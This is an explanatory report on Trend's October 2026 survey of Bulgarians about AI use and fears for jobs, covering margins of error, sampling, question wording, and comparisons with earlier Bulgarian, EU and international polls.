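# Trend's October 2026 survey of Bulgarians on AI and jobs

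## Who ran the survey, and what did it find?

Trend, a Bulgarian research centre, surveyed 1,002 Bulgarians in October 2026 about how they use artificial intelligence (AI) and what they expect from it. AI Expo Bulgaria 2026, an event about AI, commissioned the survey, and Trend published the results on 20 November. About a third of respondents said they use AI at least several times a week, 75% saw it as a threat to jobs, and 76% expected it to change their life and work within five years.

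### Trend, its client and its sample

Trend had also polled Bulgarians on AI in June 2023, for the newspaper *24 Chasa*. According to *Survey* (2023), a report by Bulgarian national television (BNT), interviewers with tablets spoke face to face to 1,008 people aged 18 and over. The 2026 sample is almost the same size, so Trend may have used the same method again, but this is unconfirmed, as are the exact dates in October and the minimum age of respondents.

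The client was very probably the AI forum that met in Sofia on the day the results came out. Дума's *Международен форум за внедряването и използването на AI се провежда в София* (2026), a newspaper notice from that morning, describes a meeting on AI in public administration, business and policy, where President Iliana Yotova was to greet the participants. They were also going to discuss what people expect and fear from AI, which the poll's main results cover too. The notice does not name the event, but Vesti.bg's *Йотова настоя за национална AI платформа с акцент върху защитата на децата*, a news report on Yotova's call for a national AI platform, lists "AI EXPO Bulgaria 2026" among its keywords. On the same day, 20 November, Атанасов (2026), in *Илияна Йотова*, covered her remarks on Bulgaria's chance of becoming a technological leader.

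News reports apply the poll's results to Bulgarians in general, which is justified only if Trend's 1,002 respondents were a representative sample, meaning they matched the adult population on traits such as age, sex and place of residence. Pollsters can adjust for a poor match by weighting the answers. For example, if villagers made up 10% of a sample but 20% of all adults, each villager's answer would count double. It is unconfirmed which traits Trend matched and whether it weighted the answers.

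The 75% of Trend's respondents who saw a threat to jobs represent about four million people, if Trend sampled the same population as Myara, another Bulgarian agency. In March 2025, Myara estimated that 1% of its adult sample represented about 54,000 people, according to BNT's *More than 42% of Bulgarians accept the development of artificial intelligence*. That implies a population of some 5.4 million adults, so each Trend respondent would represent roughly 5,400 people.

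### The published answers

The known results cover three subjects, probably with one question on each, and Trend may have asked other questions. The head counts below are the reported percentages multiplied by the sample size. If Trend weighted the answers, the number of people who gave each one will differ somewhat.

| Answer | Share | Respondents, out of 1,002 |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI at least several times a week | about a third | about 334 |
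| See a threat to jobs | 75% | about 752 |
| Expect AI to change their life and work within five years | 76% | about 762 |
| Do not expect such a change | 11% | about 110 |

Fakti.bg's *Тренд*, a news report of 20 November, says "every third Bulgarian" uses AI either daily or a few times a week. The other two thirds must include both occasional users and people who never use it, but how they divide is unconfirmed. Fakti.bg ran the story under the line that AI is already part of everyday life for a considerable part of Bulgarian society. That is a fair description of a third, though most respondents were not regular users.

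The 75% could reflect a belief that AI threatens jobs in the country or the economy as a whole (general job worry), or a belief that it threatens the respondent's own job or field of work (own-job worry). A pensioner can have the first worry without the second, and so can an electrician who expects AI to threaten only translators' jobs. In 2023, according to BTA's *Trend Poll*, Trend reported concern about respondents' own field of work separately from the belief that AI would lead to job losses.

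The exact wording of Trend's 2026 question is unconfirmed, but the Bulgarian phrasing in Fakti.bg suggests general worry about jobs. The phrase is "заплаха за работните места", literally "a threat to the jobs", with no possessive. A journalist summarising answers about people's own jobs would more naturally have written "their jobs", and the same report does use a possessive for the five-year expectation, which concerns "their" life and work. This isn't proof, because the wording comes from a journalist's summary rather than the questionnaire. The safer reading is that three quarters of respondents believe AI endangers jobs in general, and the figure doesn't show that as many fear for their own.

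It is also unclear whether Trend itself used the word "threat". Interviewers may have asked whether AI threatens jobs, or they may have offered a milder statement, such as "some jobs will disappear", which the newsroom then made stronger. There is also no breakdown of the remaining 25%. Presumably some saw no threat and others had no opinion, but public opinion would be rather different if 20% of respondents firmly disagreed than if 5% did.

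ΚΥΠΕ's *Το 76% των Βουλγάρων αναμένει ότι η ΤΝ θα αλλάξει τη ζωή* (2026), a report that the Cyprus News Agency carried jointly with the Bulgarian agency BTA, says that 76% expect AI to change life within five years, about seven times the 11% who expect no such change. The remaining 13% or so, about 130 people, presumably did not know or did not answer.

Unlike the 75%, the 76% is about respondents' own lives. It isn't a measure of fear, because it doesn't separate people who expect AI to help them from people who expect it to harm them. It could include someone who expects AI to take over the dull half of the working day and someone who expects to be dismissed. "Life and work" is also broad, so a retired person could agree while thinking only of life.

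### How the answers overlap

The totals of 75% and 76% are nearly equal, but they don't show that the same Bulgarians both expect upheaval and dread it. If Trend put both questions to the whole sample, the share who gave both answers could be anywhere from 51% (75 + 76 − 100) to 75%.

The published totals also do not show whether regular users of AI are less worried about jobs than everyone else. About 250 respondents did not say they saw a threat. If all of them were regular users, about 84 of the 334 regular users, or a quarter, would still have said they saw one. If none of them were, all 334 would have. Regular users could therefore be far less worried than other people, or more worried. Only a breakdown of the threat answers by use of AI could settle this, and Trend's figures on that, like any by age, education or place of residence, remain unconfirmed.

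## How precise are the figures, and what could distort them?

If Trend drew its sample purely at random, the 75% figure for people who saw a threat to jobs has a margin of error of about 2.7 percentage points either way. That margin covers only the effect of chance on who ended up in the sample. Errors from other sources, such as a leading question or a group of people who never answer, can be several times larger.

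### The margin of error

For a share p among n people, the usual formula is:

margin of error = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

The term p(1 − p) measures how divided people are. It is largest at 50% and falls to zero when everyone gives the same answer, because then it doesn't matter whom the interviewers pick. Dividing by n makes the margin shrink as the sample grows, but because of the square root, Trend would need about 4,000 respondents to halve its margin. Everything after the 1.96 is the standard error, the typical distance between a sample's result and the true share. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives 95% confidence. If Trend repeated the survey many times with fresh random samples, the range would contain the true share about 95 times in 100.

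For 75% of 1,002 people, p(1 − p) is 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.1875. Dividing by 1,002 gives 0.000187, the square root of that is 0.0137, and 1.96 times 0.0137 is 0.027, or 2.7 percentage points. The true share would then probably lie between 72.3% and 77.7%. For the third who use AI at least several times a week, the margin is 2.9 points, which gives a range of about 30% to 36%. The formula doesn't include Bulgaria's population because a random sample of a thousand is about as precise for five million people as for fifty million.

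Bulgarian agencies seem to use this simple version of the formula. BNT reported that Myara gave a "maximum standard deviation" of ±3.5% for shares of 50% in its March 2025 telephone poll of 801 adults. The formula also gives 3.5 points for that sample, so the figure is a 95% margin of error, which is about twice the standard error.

Smaller groups have much wider margins of error. If 200 of Trend's respondents were under 30 and 75% of them saw a threat, the margin on that 75% would be 6 points. A gap of up to about 8 points between two groups of 200 could easily be chance. Researchers interested in a particular group therefore interview more of its members. For King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), a study of British attitudes, the pollster Opinium surveyed 1,000 university students separately from the general public, so the margin on a 75% share of students would be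 under 3 points.

### Weighting and clustering

The formula assumes that Trend picked each respondent independently and counted every answer equally. Face-to-face surveys rarely work like that, because sending an interviewer to a thousand scattered addresses costs too much. Gallup's *Bulgaria 2025 Methodology* (2026) describes the usual solution, which is to interview people in clusters. Gallup divided the country into strata, selected clusters using census data and information on polling stations, and completed 1,015 face-to-face interviews in them. Neighbours resemble each other, so a pollster learns less about Bulgaria from ten interviews on one street in a mining town than from ten interviews in ten towns.

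Statisticians express the loss of precision as a design effect, which is the variance of a result under the survey's actual design divided by its variance under a simple random sample of the same size. For clusters of m interviews, the design effect is roughly 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ measures how alike people in a cluster are. With ten interviews per cluster and a ρ of 0.05, the design effect is 1.45.

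Weighting also makes the figures less precise. In the earlier example, where each villager's answer counts double, the weights alone produce a design effect of about 1.1.

The margin of error grows with the square root of the design effect. With a design effect of 1.5, Trend's 1,002 interviews are as precise as 668 independent ones, and the margin on a 75% result rises from 2.7 to 3.3 percentage points. Trend's actual design effect is unconfirmed, so the right-hand column below uses 1.5, a plausible value for a survey of this kind.

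| Result | Margin, simple random sample | Margin, design effect of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A third use AI at least several times a week | ±2.9 | ±3.6 |
| 75% see a threat to jobs | ±2.7 | ±3.3 |
| 76% expect a change in their life and work | ±2.6 | ±3.2 |
| 11% expect no such change | ±1.9 | ±2.4 |
| 75% in a subgroup of 200 | ±6.0 | ±7.4 |

None of this casts doubt on the main result. Even with a design effect of 3, which would be high, the margin of error on the 75% figure would be under 5 percentage points.

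### Who answers, and how

Some people can't take part. Gallup's Bulgarian survey, for instance, covers only households, which excludes residents of care homes and prisons. Many more people refuse or are out when the interviewer calls. The resulting error depends on how many people are missing and how different their answers would have been. Suppose 60% of the people Trend approached declined, and 65% of them would have seen a threat to jobs, compared with 75% of those who took part. The true share would be 69%, and the published figure would be 6 points too high. A larger sample wouldn't correct this, because the extra respondents would also be people who agree to interviews.

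People are more likely to take part in a survey when the subject interests them. In an experiment with groups such as teachers and new parents, Robert Groves, Stanley Presser and Sarah Dipko found in *The Role of Topic Interest in Survey Participation Decisions* (2004) that the odds of cooperating were about 40% higher when the topic was close to the person's own concerns. If Trend's interviewers introduced their survey as one about AI, some people who never use AI probably declined, and the "third" of regular users would be somewhat too high. The effect on the 75% is harder to guess, because someone bored by AI may have no view on it but could just as easily dislike it.

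How a pollster reaches people matters a great deal because the survey asks about a technology used mostly online. NSI's *ICT usage in households and by individuals*, an official Bulgarian survey, found that in 2025 half of people aged 16–24 used generative AI (tools such as ChatGPT that produce text or images), but only 3.3% of those aged 65–74 did. An online panel can include only those pensioners who are online. If a fifth of adults are rarely online and 5% of them use AI regularly, compared with 40% of everyone else, the true share of regular users is 33%, but a survey of the online population would find 40%. Weighting by age would not remove the error, because 70-year-olds who answer web surveys would still represent those who have never owned a computer.

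A Romanian poll may show how much online recruitment can inflate figures for AI use. More than 80% of Romanians use AI in at least one part of their lives, according to an AtlasIntel survey that Romania Insider's *Survey* (2026) covered in July. AtlasIntel usually recruits respondents online. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, put use of generative AI in Romania at about 18% for 2025. Growth in use and AtlasIntel's broader question must account for part of the gap, but online recruitment probably accounts for much of it.

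Trend interviewed face to face in 2023, and if it did so again in 2026, it avoided this problem. Face-to-face surveys can still disagree widely. BTA's *Bulgaria at European Average in Use of Generative AI* reports that another Bulgarian agency, Alpha Research, interviewed 1,000 adults in person in July 2025 and found that 44% used generative AI. The official figure from NSI for the same year was 22.5%. The 21.5-point difference is about seven times Alpha Research's margin of error. Definitions may explain some of it, because NSI counted people who used AI to create text, images, code and other data, and a person who only asks ChatGPT about a recipe might not say yes to that. Some people may also have told an interviewer that they use AI to avoid seeming behind the times.

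The same doubts apply to Trend's figure of a third. It is unconfirmed whether the question covered only chatbots or AI in general, which could include machine translation and the summaries above search results. The 2.9-point margin of error is therefore a poor guide to how much the figure might differ from another agency's.

### How wording can change the answer

Some survey respondents agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads to them, a tendency called acquiescence. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser tested it in the 1970s, in experiments they collected in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). They split a sample of Americans at random. About 60% of one group agreed that individuals are more to blame for crime than social conditions are, and about 57% of another agreed that social conditions are more to blame. Both can't be the majority view, so many people must have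 agreed out of politeness or because they had no firm opinion. When a third group had to choose between the two causes, only 46% blamed individuals.

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, found a larger effect in an experiment described in its guide *Writing Survey Questions*. When interviewers asked whether military strength is the best way to ensure peace, 55% agreed, but only 33% chose it when the question offered diplomacy as the alternative. Jon Krosnick and Presser, who reviewed many such studies in *Question and Questionnaire Design* (2010), put the usual effect of acquiescence at about ten points.

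Trend may have used the agree/disagree format, which is common enough in the region. CVVM's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a Czech survey from this spring, asked people whether they agreed with selected statements about AI. If Trend's interviewers read out a sentence such as "AI is a threat to jobs", a balanced question might have lowered the share by 10 to 20 points, from about three quarters to between 55% and 65%, which would still be a majority.

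A balanced question would let respondents choose between fewer jobs, more jobs and no real change. This would reduce acquiescence, but it would also change what respondents are judging, from whether AI might destroy jobs to how it will affect the total number. Someone who expects AI to destroy 50,000 Bulgarian jobs and create 60,000 could sincerely call it a threat to jobs and still choose "more jobs". Such mixed views are common. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), majorities in most countries say that AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, even as nervousness about it grows.

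Balanced questions also offer people an alternative to agreeing. Pew asked people in 37 countries whether AI would destroy or create jobs. In Nigeria, 26% expected it to destroy jobs and 27% expected it to create them, according to APN's *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), a Russian news report. The other 47% gave neither answer. If interviewers had asked Nigerians only whether AI threatens jobs, some of that 47% would surely have said yes.

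However, the wording of the question did not necessarily produce Trend's 75%, since a balanced question can also reveal widespread worry. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an American poll by Quinnipiac University, offered respondents a choice between more job opportunities, fewer and little difference, and seven in ten expected fewer.

The word "threat" could even have lowered the figure, because a Bulgarian who expects some jobs to disappear might balk at calling that a threat. Donald Rugg's *Experiments in Wording Questions* (1941) reported a similar effect in a 1940 poll of Americans. In one group, 46% said the country should forbid public speeches against democracy, while in another, 62% said it should not allow them. The two answers mean the same thing in practice, but people were less willing to endorse the harsher word, "forbid".

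If Trend's question on jobs had no option for people without an opinion, some of the 75% may be people who had hardly thought about the issue until the interviewer asked. Myara's 2025 survey let respondents say that they were not familiar with the issue of AI, and 37% did so, while 42% were concerned and 18.7% enthusiastic. Among those who took a side, 69% were concerned. BNR's *Gallup* reports a similar pattern in Gallup International's Bulgarian poll, in which 38% saw more problems in AI and 21% more opportunities, but a third did not have enough information to say.

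### Jobs in general and one's own job

The Bulgarian phrasing suggests that the 75% measures worry about jobs in general. If so, the share of people who fear for their own work could be far lower. Pew's *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers* (2023), a survey of about 11,000 Americans, found a gap of this kind. 62% expected AI to have a major impact on workers generally over the next 20 years, but only 28% expected a major impact on themselves. The same people answered both questions, so the 34-point gap can't come from differences between samples. However, Pew asked about impact, which could be good or bad, and not about worry.

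Two other American surveys come closer to measuring worry about losing work. In 2023 Gallup and Bentley University found that 75% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States over the next ten years. In a separate Gallup poll that year, 22% of workers were worried that technology would make their own jobs obsolete. The samples and wording differ, so the 53-point gap is only a rough measure. Still, the 75% figure matches Trend's, and a much smaller share of American workers worried about their own jobs.

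The gap probably exists partly because people know their own jobs in detail and other people's mostly from the news. A nurse knows how much of her shift is spent lifting, reassuring and improvising, but may know nothing about a translator's day except that ChatGPT can translate. Retired people widen the gap further.

The gap between general worry and worry about one's own job has looked smaller in Bulgaria. In the earlier Trend poll, 45% expected job losses and 37% were concerned about their own field of work. Trend's October 2026 figure of 75% for general worry is compatible with own-job worry of about 62%, if the ratio between the two was the same as in that poll, or 22%, if it was the same as in the two Gallup polls.

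### What a sponsor can influence

AI Expo Bulgaria 2026, the survey's client, has an interest in AI. A client can usually choose a survey's topics, suggest wordings, ask for an easy opening question and influence the order of the questions. Order can matter because people who have just described how AI helps them may be less inclined to call it a threat. A client can also decide which results to promote, and if interviewers name the client at the door, that may influence who agrees to talk. Once the questionnaire is final, the client cannot easily influence the answers, provided that the agency draws the sample and processes the data.

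There is no evidence that AI Expo did any of this improperly, and it isn't obvious which results would have suited it. High use and an expectation of great change both make an AI event look relevant. Widespread fear for jobs is bad publicity for the technology, though it might draw people to a panel on the future of work. According to ΚΥΠΕ, Trend also published the findings on its own website, so the public did not have to rely only on the client for them.

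Surveys with commercial backers do sometimes publish results those backers would not welcome. Amazon Web Services, which sells AI services, was one of four partners in Insight Intelligence's *Svenska folket och AI 2026* (2026), a Swedish survey, alongside two public-sector bodies and a copyright organisation. The survey found that 70% of Swedes use AI at least weekly, which is presumably good news for Amazon, but also that attitudes to AI were more negative than ever before.

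A sponsor's most likely effect is to keep some results out of the news. Trend may also have asked Bulgarians whether AI would create jobs, or whether they feared for their own, and those answers could make the 75% figure look milder or more alarming.

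## Have Bulgarians become more worried about AI?

Bulgarians have probably become more worried about AI's effect on jobs since 2023, but by less than the published figures suggest. In the earlier Trend poll, 45% said AI would lead to job losses, and in October 2026, 75% saw a threat to jobs. That difference is far too large to be chance, but Trend seems to have changed the question, which could account for around half of the difference. The growth in AI use is much clearer, because Bulgaria's National Statistical Institute (NSI) now measures it every year.

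### The earlier surveys

At least four polls asked Bulgarians about AI before October 2026. In the table, a dash means that no result is known.

| Fieldwork | Pollster | Sample and mode | Jobs | AI as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Trend | 1,008, face to face | 45% expect job losses | about 40% have a negative attitude |
| Probably late 2023 or early 2024 | Gallup International | unconfirmed | – | 38% see more problems than opportunities |
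| March 2025 | Myara | 801, by telephone | 54% think job losses more likely | 42% are concerned |
| July 2025 | Alpha Research | 1,000, face to face | – | 32% see a threat to humanity |
| October 2026 | Trend | 1,002, mode unconfirmed | 75% see a threat | – |

The two Trend polls are 40 months apart, but the earlier one can look more recent because Bulgarian National Radio (BNR) and the news agency BTA display the latest headlines around old stories. BNR's *1 in 5 Bulgarians believe AI should be banned*, which covers the earlier poll, appears next to news from November 2025. BNT dated its own report 11 July 2023 and gave the interview dates as 10 to 16 June of that year. A reader who relied on the 2025 date would think worry had risen by 30 points in about a year.

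BNR gave no date for the Gallup International poll. The story's number in BNR's archive falls between those of stories from July 2023 and April 2025, which suggests it was published in the spring of 2024. The Bulgarian figures seem to belong to a global survey, which takes months to complete, so the interviews may date from late 2023. BNR's *One out of five Bulgarians approves the development of artificial intelligence* (2025), on Myara's poll, came out on 4 April, and BNR's *Bulgarian users divided over AI* (2025), on Alpha Research's poll, came out on 29 July, each about two weeks after the interviews ended.

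Trend surveyed Bulgarians in June 2023, about half a year after ChatGPT's release. Among respondents, 63% said they knew what AI was, and nearly two thirds had no interest in news about it. Only 4% thought AI would create jobs, while 45% expected job losses. Overall, 37% were worried about their own field of work, with the lowest share among people under 30. Asked what should happen to AI, 57% wanted it regulated so that it would not endanger people, 19% wanted it banned because it endangers people, and 8% wanted it to develop freely because it would help people. Respondents accepted AI most readily in call centres and the technology sector, and distrusted it most in medicine and self-driving cars. Most also wouldn't have trusted it in education, financial services, accounting or journalism.

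The reports disagree on how many people disliked AI in general in 2023. BNT put the share with a negative attitude at one in ten, while BTA and BNR put it at four in ten. The higher figure is almost certainly right, because 19% of the same sample wanted to ban AI, and few people would want to ban something they didn't dislike.

In the Gallup International poll, 38% of Bulgarians saw more problems in AI and 21% saw more opportunities. Its published results don't cover jobs, so the poll can only help to trace attitudes to AI as a whole.

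When Myara asked about jobs in March 2025, 54.2% thought AI was more likely to lead to job losses, according to BNT. Another 21.1% saw it as an opportunity for relief (presumably from some of the burden of work), 20.1% said they didn't know enough, and nearly 5% couldn't decide. Only 42% said they were concerned about AI in general, so at least 12% of the sample expected job losses without saying they were concerned. Some of them were probably among the 37% who said they weren't familiar with AI, since only about half as many said they didn't know enough to judge its effect on jobs.

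In Alpha Research's poll of 7–14 July 2025, 36% of respondents believed that generative AI would benefit humanity by speeding up progress in fields such as science and medicine, and 32% believed that it threatened humanity. The 32% doesn't belong in a series with the figures on jobs, even though Alpha Research and Trend's 2026 survey both used a word like "threat", because a person who doesn't think AI endangers humanity can still expect it to eliminate jobs.

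### From 45% to 75%

The 45% has a margin of error of 3.1 points and the 75% has one of 2.7. The margin for the 30-point gap between them is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins, or 4.1 points. A design effect of 1.5 would raise that to 5 points. If Trend had asked the same question both times, the true rise would therefore be between 25 and 35 points.

But Trend probably didn't ask the same question in both years. In 2023 some respondents said AI would create jobs, so Trend evidently offered or recorded that answer. Besides the 45% and the 4%, 51% gave neither answer. Presumably some of them expected little change, or losses and gains that would cancel out, and others had no idea. Fakti.bg reported the 2026 result only as 75% seeing a threat. People who expected AI both to destroy and to create jobs had good reason to avoid both answers in 2023, but they could have agreed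 in 2026 that it threatens jobs without changing their minds.

For wording to explain the whole rise, about six in ten of that 51% would have had to say they saw a threat if Trend had asked in 2023. This is possible, since 76% of the 2023 sample chose either a ban or regulation, and both answers mentioned danger to people. But regulation was also the moderate option, between a ban and complete freedom, and many people may have picked it for that reason.

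The American experiments on crime and military strength suggest a smaller effect. In these experiments, between a quarter and a third of the people who would not have chosen a statement over its alternative still agreed with it when it was presented alone. If the same proportion of the 55% who did not choose job losses in 2023 had agreed that AI threatened jobs, the 2023 figure would have been about 59% to 63%. The real rise would then be 12 to 16 points, roughly half the apparent one.

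This estimate could be wrong in either direction. The effect of wording could be larger, because half of Trend's 2023 respondents took no side, and such people are probably easier to sway than Americans with opinions on crime. If Trend's 2026 question did offer an alternative, more of the rise is real.

Myara's poll is some evidence that opinion did move. Its 54.2% is 9 points above the figure in the earlier Trend poll, and the margin of error on that gap is under 6 points even with a design effect of 1.5. More people chose the answer on job losses even though Myara offered a more attractive alternative, which should have drawn people away from that answer. It is easier to believe that AI will spare people some drudgery than that it will create jobs, which is surely the main reason why 21% chose "relief" in 2025 when only 4% had chosen new jobs in 2023. The comparison is still imperfect,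 because Myara polled by telephone and asked what AI was "more likely" to do, which invites a guess from people who might otherwise have stayed neutral.

General attitudes to AI, by contrast, hardly changed before the middle of 2025. The share with a negative view was about 40% in 2023, 38% in the Gallup International poll and 42% in Myara's. The questions differed, so the similarity could be a coincidence, but a large rise in hostility over those two years would probably have been visible. Worry about jobs may have grown while general attitudes stayed the same, or most of the change may have come after March 2025, since Trend's latest figure is 21 points above Myara's.

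A change in Trend's method is unlikely to have caused the rise. If Trend moved its interviews online in 2026, the sample would have included more young people and AI users. Those groups were less fearful in the earlier polls, so including more of them should have lowered the 75% figure.

Worry about jobs in general probably rose by about 10 to 20 points between 2023 and 2026, though the rise could be much smaller or close to the full 30 points. These polls don't show whether people also became more worried about their own jobs, because there is no known 2026 figure to compare with the 37%. In its next survey, Trend could measure how much the question wording affects the answers by asking a random half of the sample the 2023 question and the other half the 2026 question.

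### Use of AI

NSI found that 22.5% of people aged 16–74 used generative AI in 2025, and News.bg reported on 4 December 2026 that the figure for 2026 was 45.3%. Both figures cover the same age group and kinds of tool, including the Bulgarian BgGPT.

| Share using generative AI | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone aged 16–74 | 22.5% | 45.3% |
| Aged 16–24 | 50.0% | 70.4% |
| Aged 65–74 | 3.3% | 11.8% |
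| With higher education | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| For private purposes | 20.2% | 44.0% |
| For work | 8.4% | 14.4% |
| For formal education | 5.2% | 7.1% |

This doubling is the best evidence of change in the Bulgarian data, because the same institute measured the same age group with what looks like the same definition. NSI also used a large sample in 2025, interviewing 8,421 people face to face in 4,258 randomly selected households from April to June. If the 2026 survey was of similar size, the margin of error on the 23-point rise is about 2 points, even after allowing generously for similarities between members of the same household.

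Eurostat's figure for Bulgaria in 2025 is also 22.5%, but it doesn't independently confirm NSI's figure, because NSI's survey is Bulgaria's part of a common European programme. The headline of BTA's *22.5% of Bulgarians Use Generative AI, Down from 32.7% EU-Wide* means that Bulgaria was below the EU average of 32.7%, not that use had fallen.

Nearly all the growth was in private use. Almost every user in 2026 used AI for private purposes, while the share of users who also used it for work fell from 37% to 32%. The share of people who said they didn't use generative AI because they didn't need it fell from 45.5% in 2025 to 31.6% in 2026, and the share who didn't know it existed fell from 6.3% to 2%. The share who didn't know how to use it hardly changed, from 9.3% to 9.2%.

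The other surveys are much harder to compare because each counted a different group: people who have ever used AI, people who used it in the last three months, or people who use it several times a week. Each group includes the next, so for the same population at the same time, the share cannot be higher under a stricter definition.

In one Czech survey, this makes a difference of 21 percentage points within the same sample. CVVM's *Umělá inteligence (AI)* (2026), the Czech release of its spring survey, reports that 72% said they used AI tools at least sometimes and 51% said they did so at least once a week. Either figure could correctly be given as the share of Czechs who use AI.

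In March 2025, 31.4% of Myara's respondents said they had used AI. A few months later, NSI found that 22.5% had used generative AI, probably within the previous three months, the usual period in Eurostat's work. Myara's higher figure is to be expected, because it asked whether people had ever used AI, and it included AI of every kind. Myara also suspected that some of the answers were insincere.

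Alpha Research's figures don't fit this pattern. It found that 44% of adults used generative AI in July 2025. According to BTA, 13% used it "actively" and 31% "occasionally". The share who currently use AI should have been no higher than the share who have ever used it, which Myara put at 31.4%. The spread of AI explains part of the difference. The share would have grown by some 8 points between the two polls at the pace of NSI's figures, about 2 points a month. The rest must come from differences in method or from exaggeration.

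The apparent growth in AI use depends heavily on which figures are compared. Comparing Alpha Research's 44% for 2025 with NSI's 45.3% for 2026 suggests that use barely changed. Comparing the 13% who said they used AI "actively" with the third who told Trend in October 2026 that they use it at least several times a week suggests that regular use became about two and a half times as common. That may be roughly right, but what respondents meant by "actively" is unconfirmed, and it could well have been every day.

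Trend's figure of a third is consistent with NSI's, though perhaps slightly high. NSI found that 45.3% of people use generative AI. If the ratio of weekly to occasional users is the same in Bulgaria as in Czechia, about 32% use it weekly. NSI's figure leaves out people over 74, and very few of them can be users, since 60% of Bulgarians aged 75–89 had never been on the internet in 2025. If people over 74 make up a tenth of adults, the estimate drops to about 29%. Trend's "several times a week" is a little stricter than "weekly", which would lower the estimate further, but use probably grew between NSI's survey and October.

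### Do people who use AI worry less?

In Alpha Research's findings, the belief that AI will benefit humanity was most common among the most active users, who were mostly university graduates and people aged 18 to 39. Fear that AI threatens humanity was most common among non-users, especially the elderly and people with less education. One in three people aged 18 to 29 used AI actively, while 81% of the oldest group had never tried it. Among graduates, 62% were users, compared with 21% of people with less education.

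Alpha Research expected Bulgarian attitudes to AI to improve as use spread, as had happened with earlier technologies that people were sceptical of at first. Use has since doubled by NSI's measure, and three quarters of Bulgarians see AI as a threat to jobs. The prediction was about AI in general, so this concern about jobs doesn't refute it. A radiographer may welcome AI that finds tumours earlier and still worry that the hospital will need fewer radiographers.

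That does cast doubt on whether using AI removes the fear. Users are younger and better educated than non-users, and either trait could make them more hopeful on its own. In Myara's poll, nearly 30% of people under 45 saw AI as an opportunity for relief, compared with 21% of all adults. A young graduate with good prospects may be less afraid of any new technology. To separate the effect of use from that of age and education, a pollster would have to compare users and non-users of the same age and schooling, or interview the same people before and after they started using AI. Neither comparison is known for Bulgaria.

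Even if using AI made people less worried, the national figure would change little. Suppose 60% of non-users and 40% of users saw AI as a threat to jobs, and everyone who took up AI became only as worried as existing users. The growth in use from 22.5% to 45.3% would then lower the national share from 55.5% to 50.9%. A modest rise in worry among both groups would more than offset that drop.

The people who took up AI in the past year may also differ from those who started earlier. They include many more pensioners, and most of them use it outside work. Alpha Research found in 2025 that 36% of Bulgarians used AI for personal interest and 18% for work or study. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan a holiday learns little about whether it could replace her at work, but after seeing it write a convincing itinerary in seconds, she may well think it could replace a travel agent.

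## Are Bulgarians more worried than people in other countries?

Bulgarians are probably more worried about AI and jobs than people in most of the world, but not much more than other Europeans and about as much as Americans. In October 2026, 75% of Trend's respondents saw AI as a threat to jobs. On the most similar questions in other surveys, 66% of EU citizens agreed that AI would destroy more jobs than it created, and 79% of Americans expected it to reduce the number of jobs in their country. Differences in wording and timing could explain these gaps.

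### The European Union

The fairest way to compare countries is to ask people in each the same question at the same time. Eurobarometer, the European Commission's series of opinion polls, did this in all 27 EU member states between 25 April and 22 May 2024. Interviewers asked 26,415 people, about 1,000 in a typical country, how far they agreed with a list of statements. Two of the statements measured general worry about jobs. According to Eurobarometer's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025), 66% agreed that because of robots and AI "more jobs will disappear than new jobs will be created", and 27% disagreed. The same share, 66%, agreed that robots and AI steal people's jobs.

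The exact share of Bulgarians who agreed with the first statement is unconfirmed, but it must be between 53% and 77%. Agreement was highest in Greece, Slovakia and Cyprus (77% to 80%) and lowest in Denmark, the Netherlands and Germany (45% to 53%). Bulgaria was one of the 21 countries in between, and in 12 of those at least 70% agreed, so it was more likely than not above the EU average. That wouldn't make it unusual, because the average is weighted by population, and Germany's large population and low worry pull it below the level of a typical member state.

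The statement about stealing jobs is closer to Trend's "threat to jobs", and by the same reasoning, between 47% and 77% of Bulgarians agreed with it. Trend's 75% would therefore have been near the top of the EU in 2024. But the Eurobarometer interviews took place almost two and a half years before Trend's. In two series of American polls, worry about jobs rose by 4 and 7 points between 2024 and 2026. If it rose as much in Europe, the EU average would now be between 70% and 73%, and Bulgaria would be only slightly above it.

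Before that, worry had been falling. The share of people in the EU who agreed that AI would destroy more jobs than it created was 8 points lower in 2024 than in 2017. It fell in Bulgaria and every other country except Belgium and Slovakia. Yet the share of Bulgarians with a positive view of robots and AI in the workplace also fell, by 8 points. Only Estonia's fell as much, and the EU average rose by one point. Bulgarians could become less worried about jobs and less positive about robots at the same time, because Eurobarometer gave automatic supermarket tills as an example of a robot, and a shopper can dislike those without expecting mass unemployment. In 2024, a majority still had a positive view in Bulgaria and every other country except Greece and Portugal.

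Many Europeans fear for jobs in general but are content with technology in their own. Among those in work, 66% said that digital technologies, including AI, had a positive impact on their job, and about 20% said it was negative. If workers agreed with the statement on job losses as often as everyone else, at least 32% of them held both views. But "digital technologies" also included laptops and smartphones, so some of these people may have had no contact with AI at work.

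Views were mixed, so summaries of the same survey could differ widely. The European Commission's press release *Commission survey shows that most Europeans support use of artificial intelligence* (2025) led with the positive answers, while Euronews (2025) put the 66% under a heading about robots stealing jobs.

A newer Eurobarometer came out in October 2026, but it polled companies, so it can't update these figures. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reports that 42% of the small and medium-sized firms surveyed already used AI or related systems to manage staff.

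### The rest of the world

Euronews' *Fear of AI job losses now outweighs hope of new jobs* (2026), published on 19 September, almost certainly describes Pew's 37-country survey. Pew had published its own account two days earlier, in Lippert's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026). Pew asked whether AI would lead to fewer jobs, more jobs or not much difference in the respondent's country over the next 20 years, and it also accepted "not sure". This question also measures general worry about jobs, but it offers respondents alternatives.

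According to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026), the median share across countries was 46% for fewer jobs, 9% for more jobs, 13% for little difference and 25% for not sure. South Korea and Australia had the highest share expecting fewer jobs, at 76%, followed by the United States at 71%. APN also reports 68% for Greece, 61% for Britain and Canada, and 60% for France.

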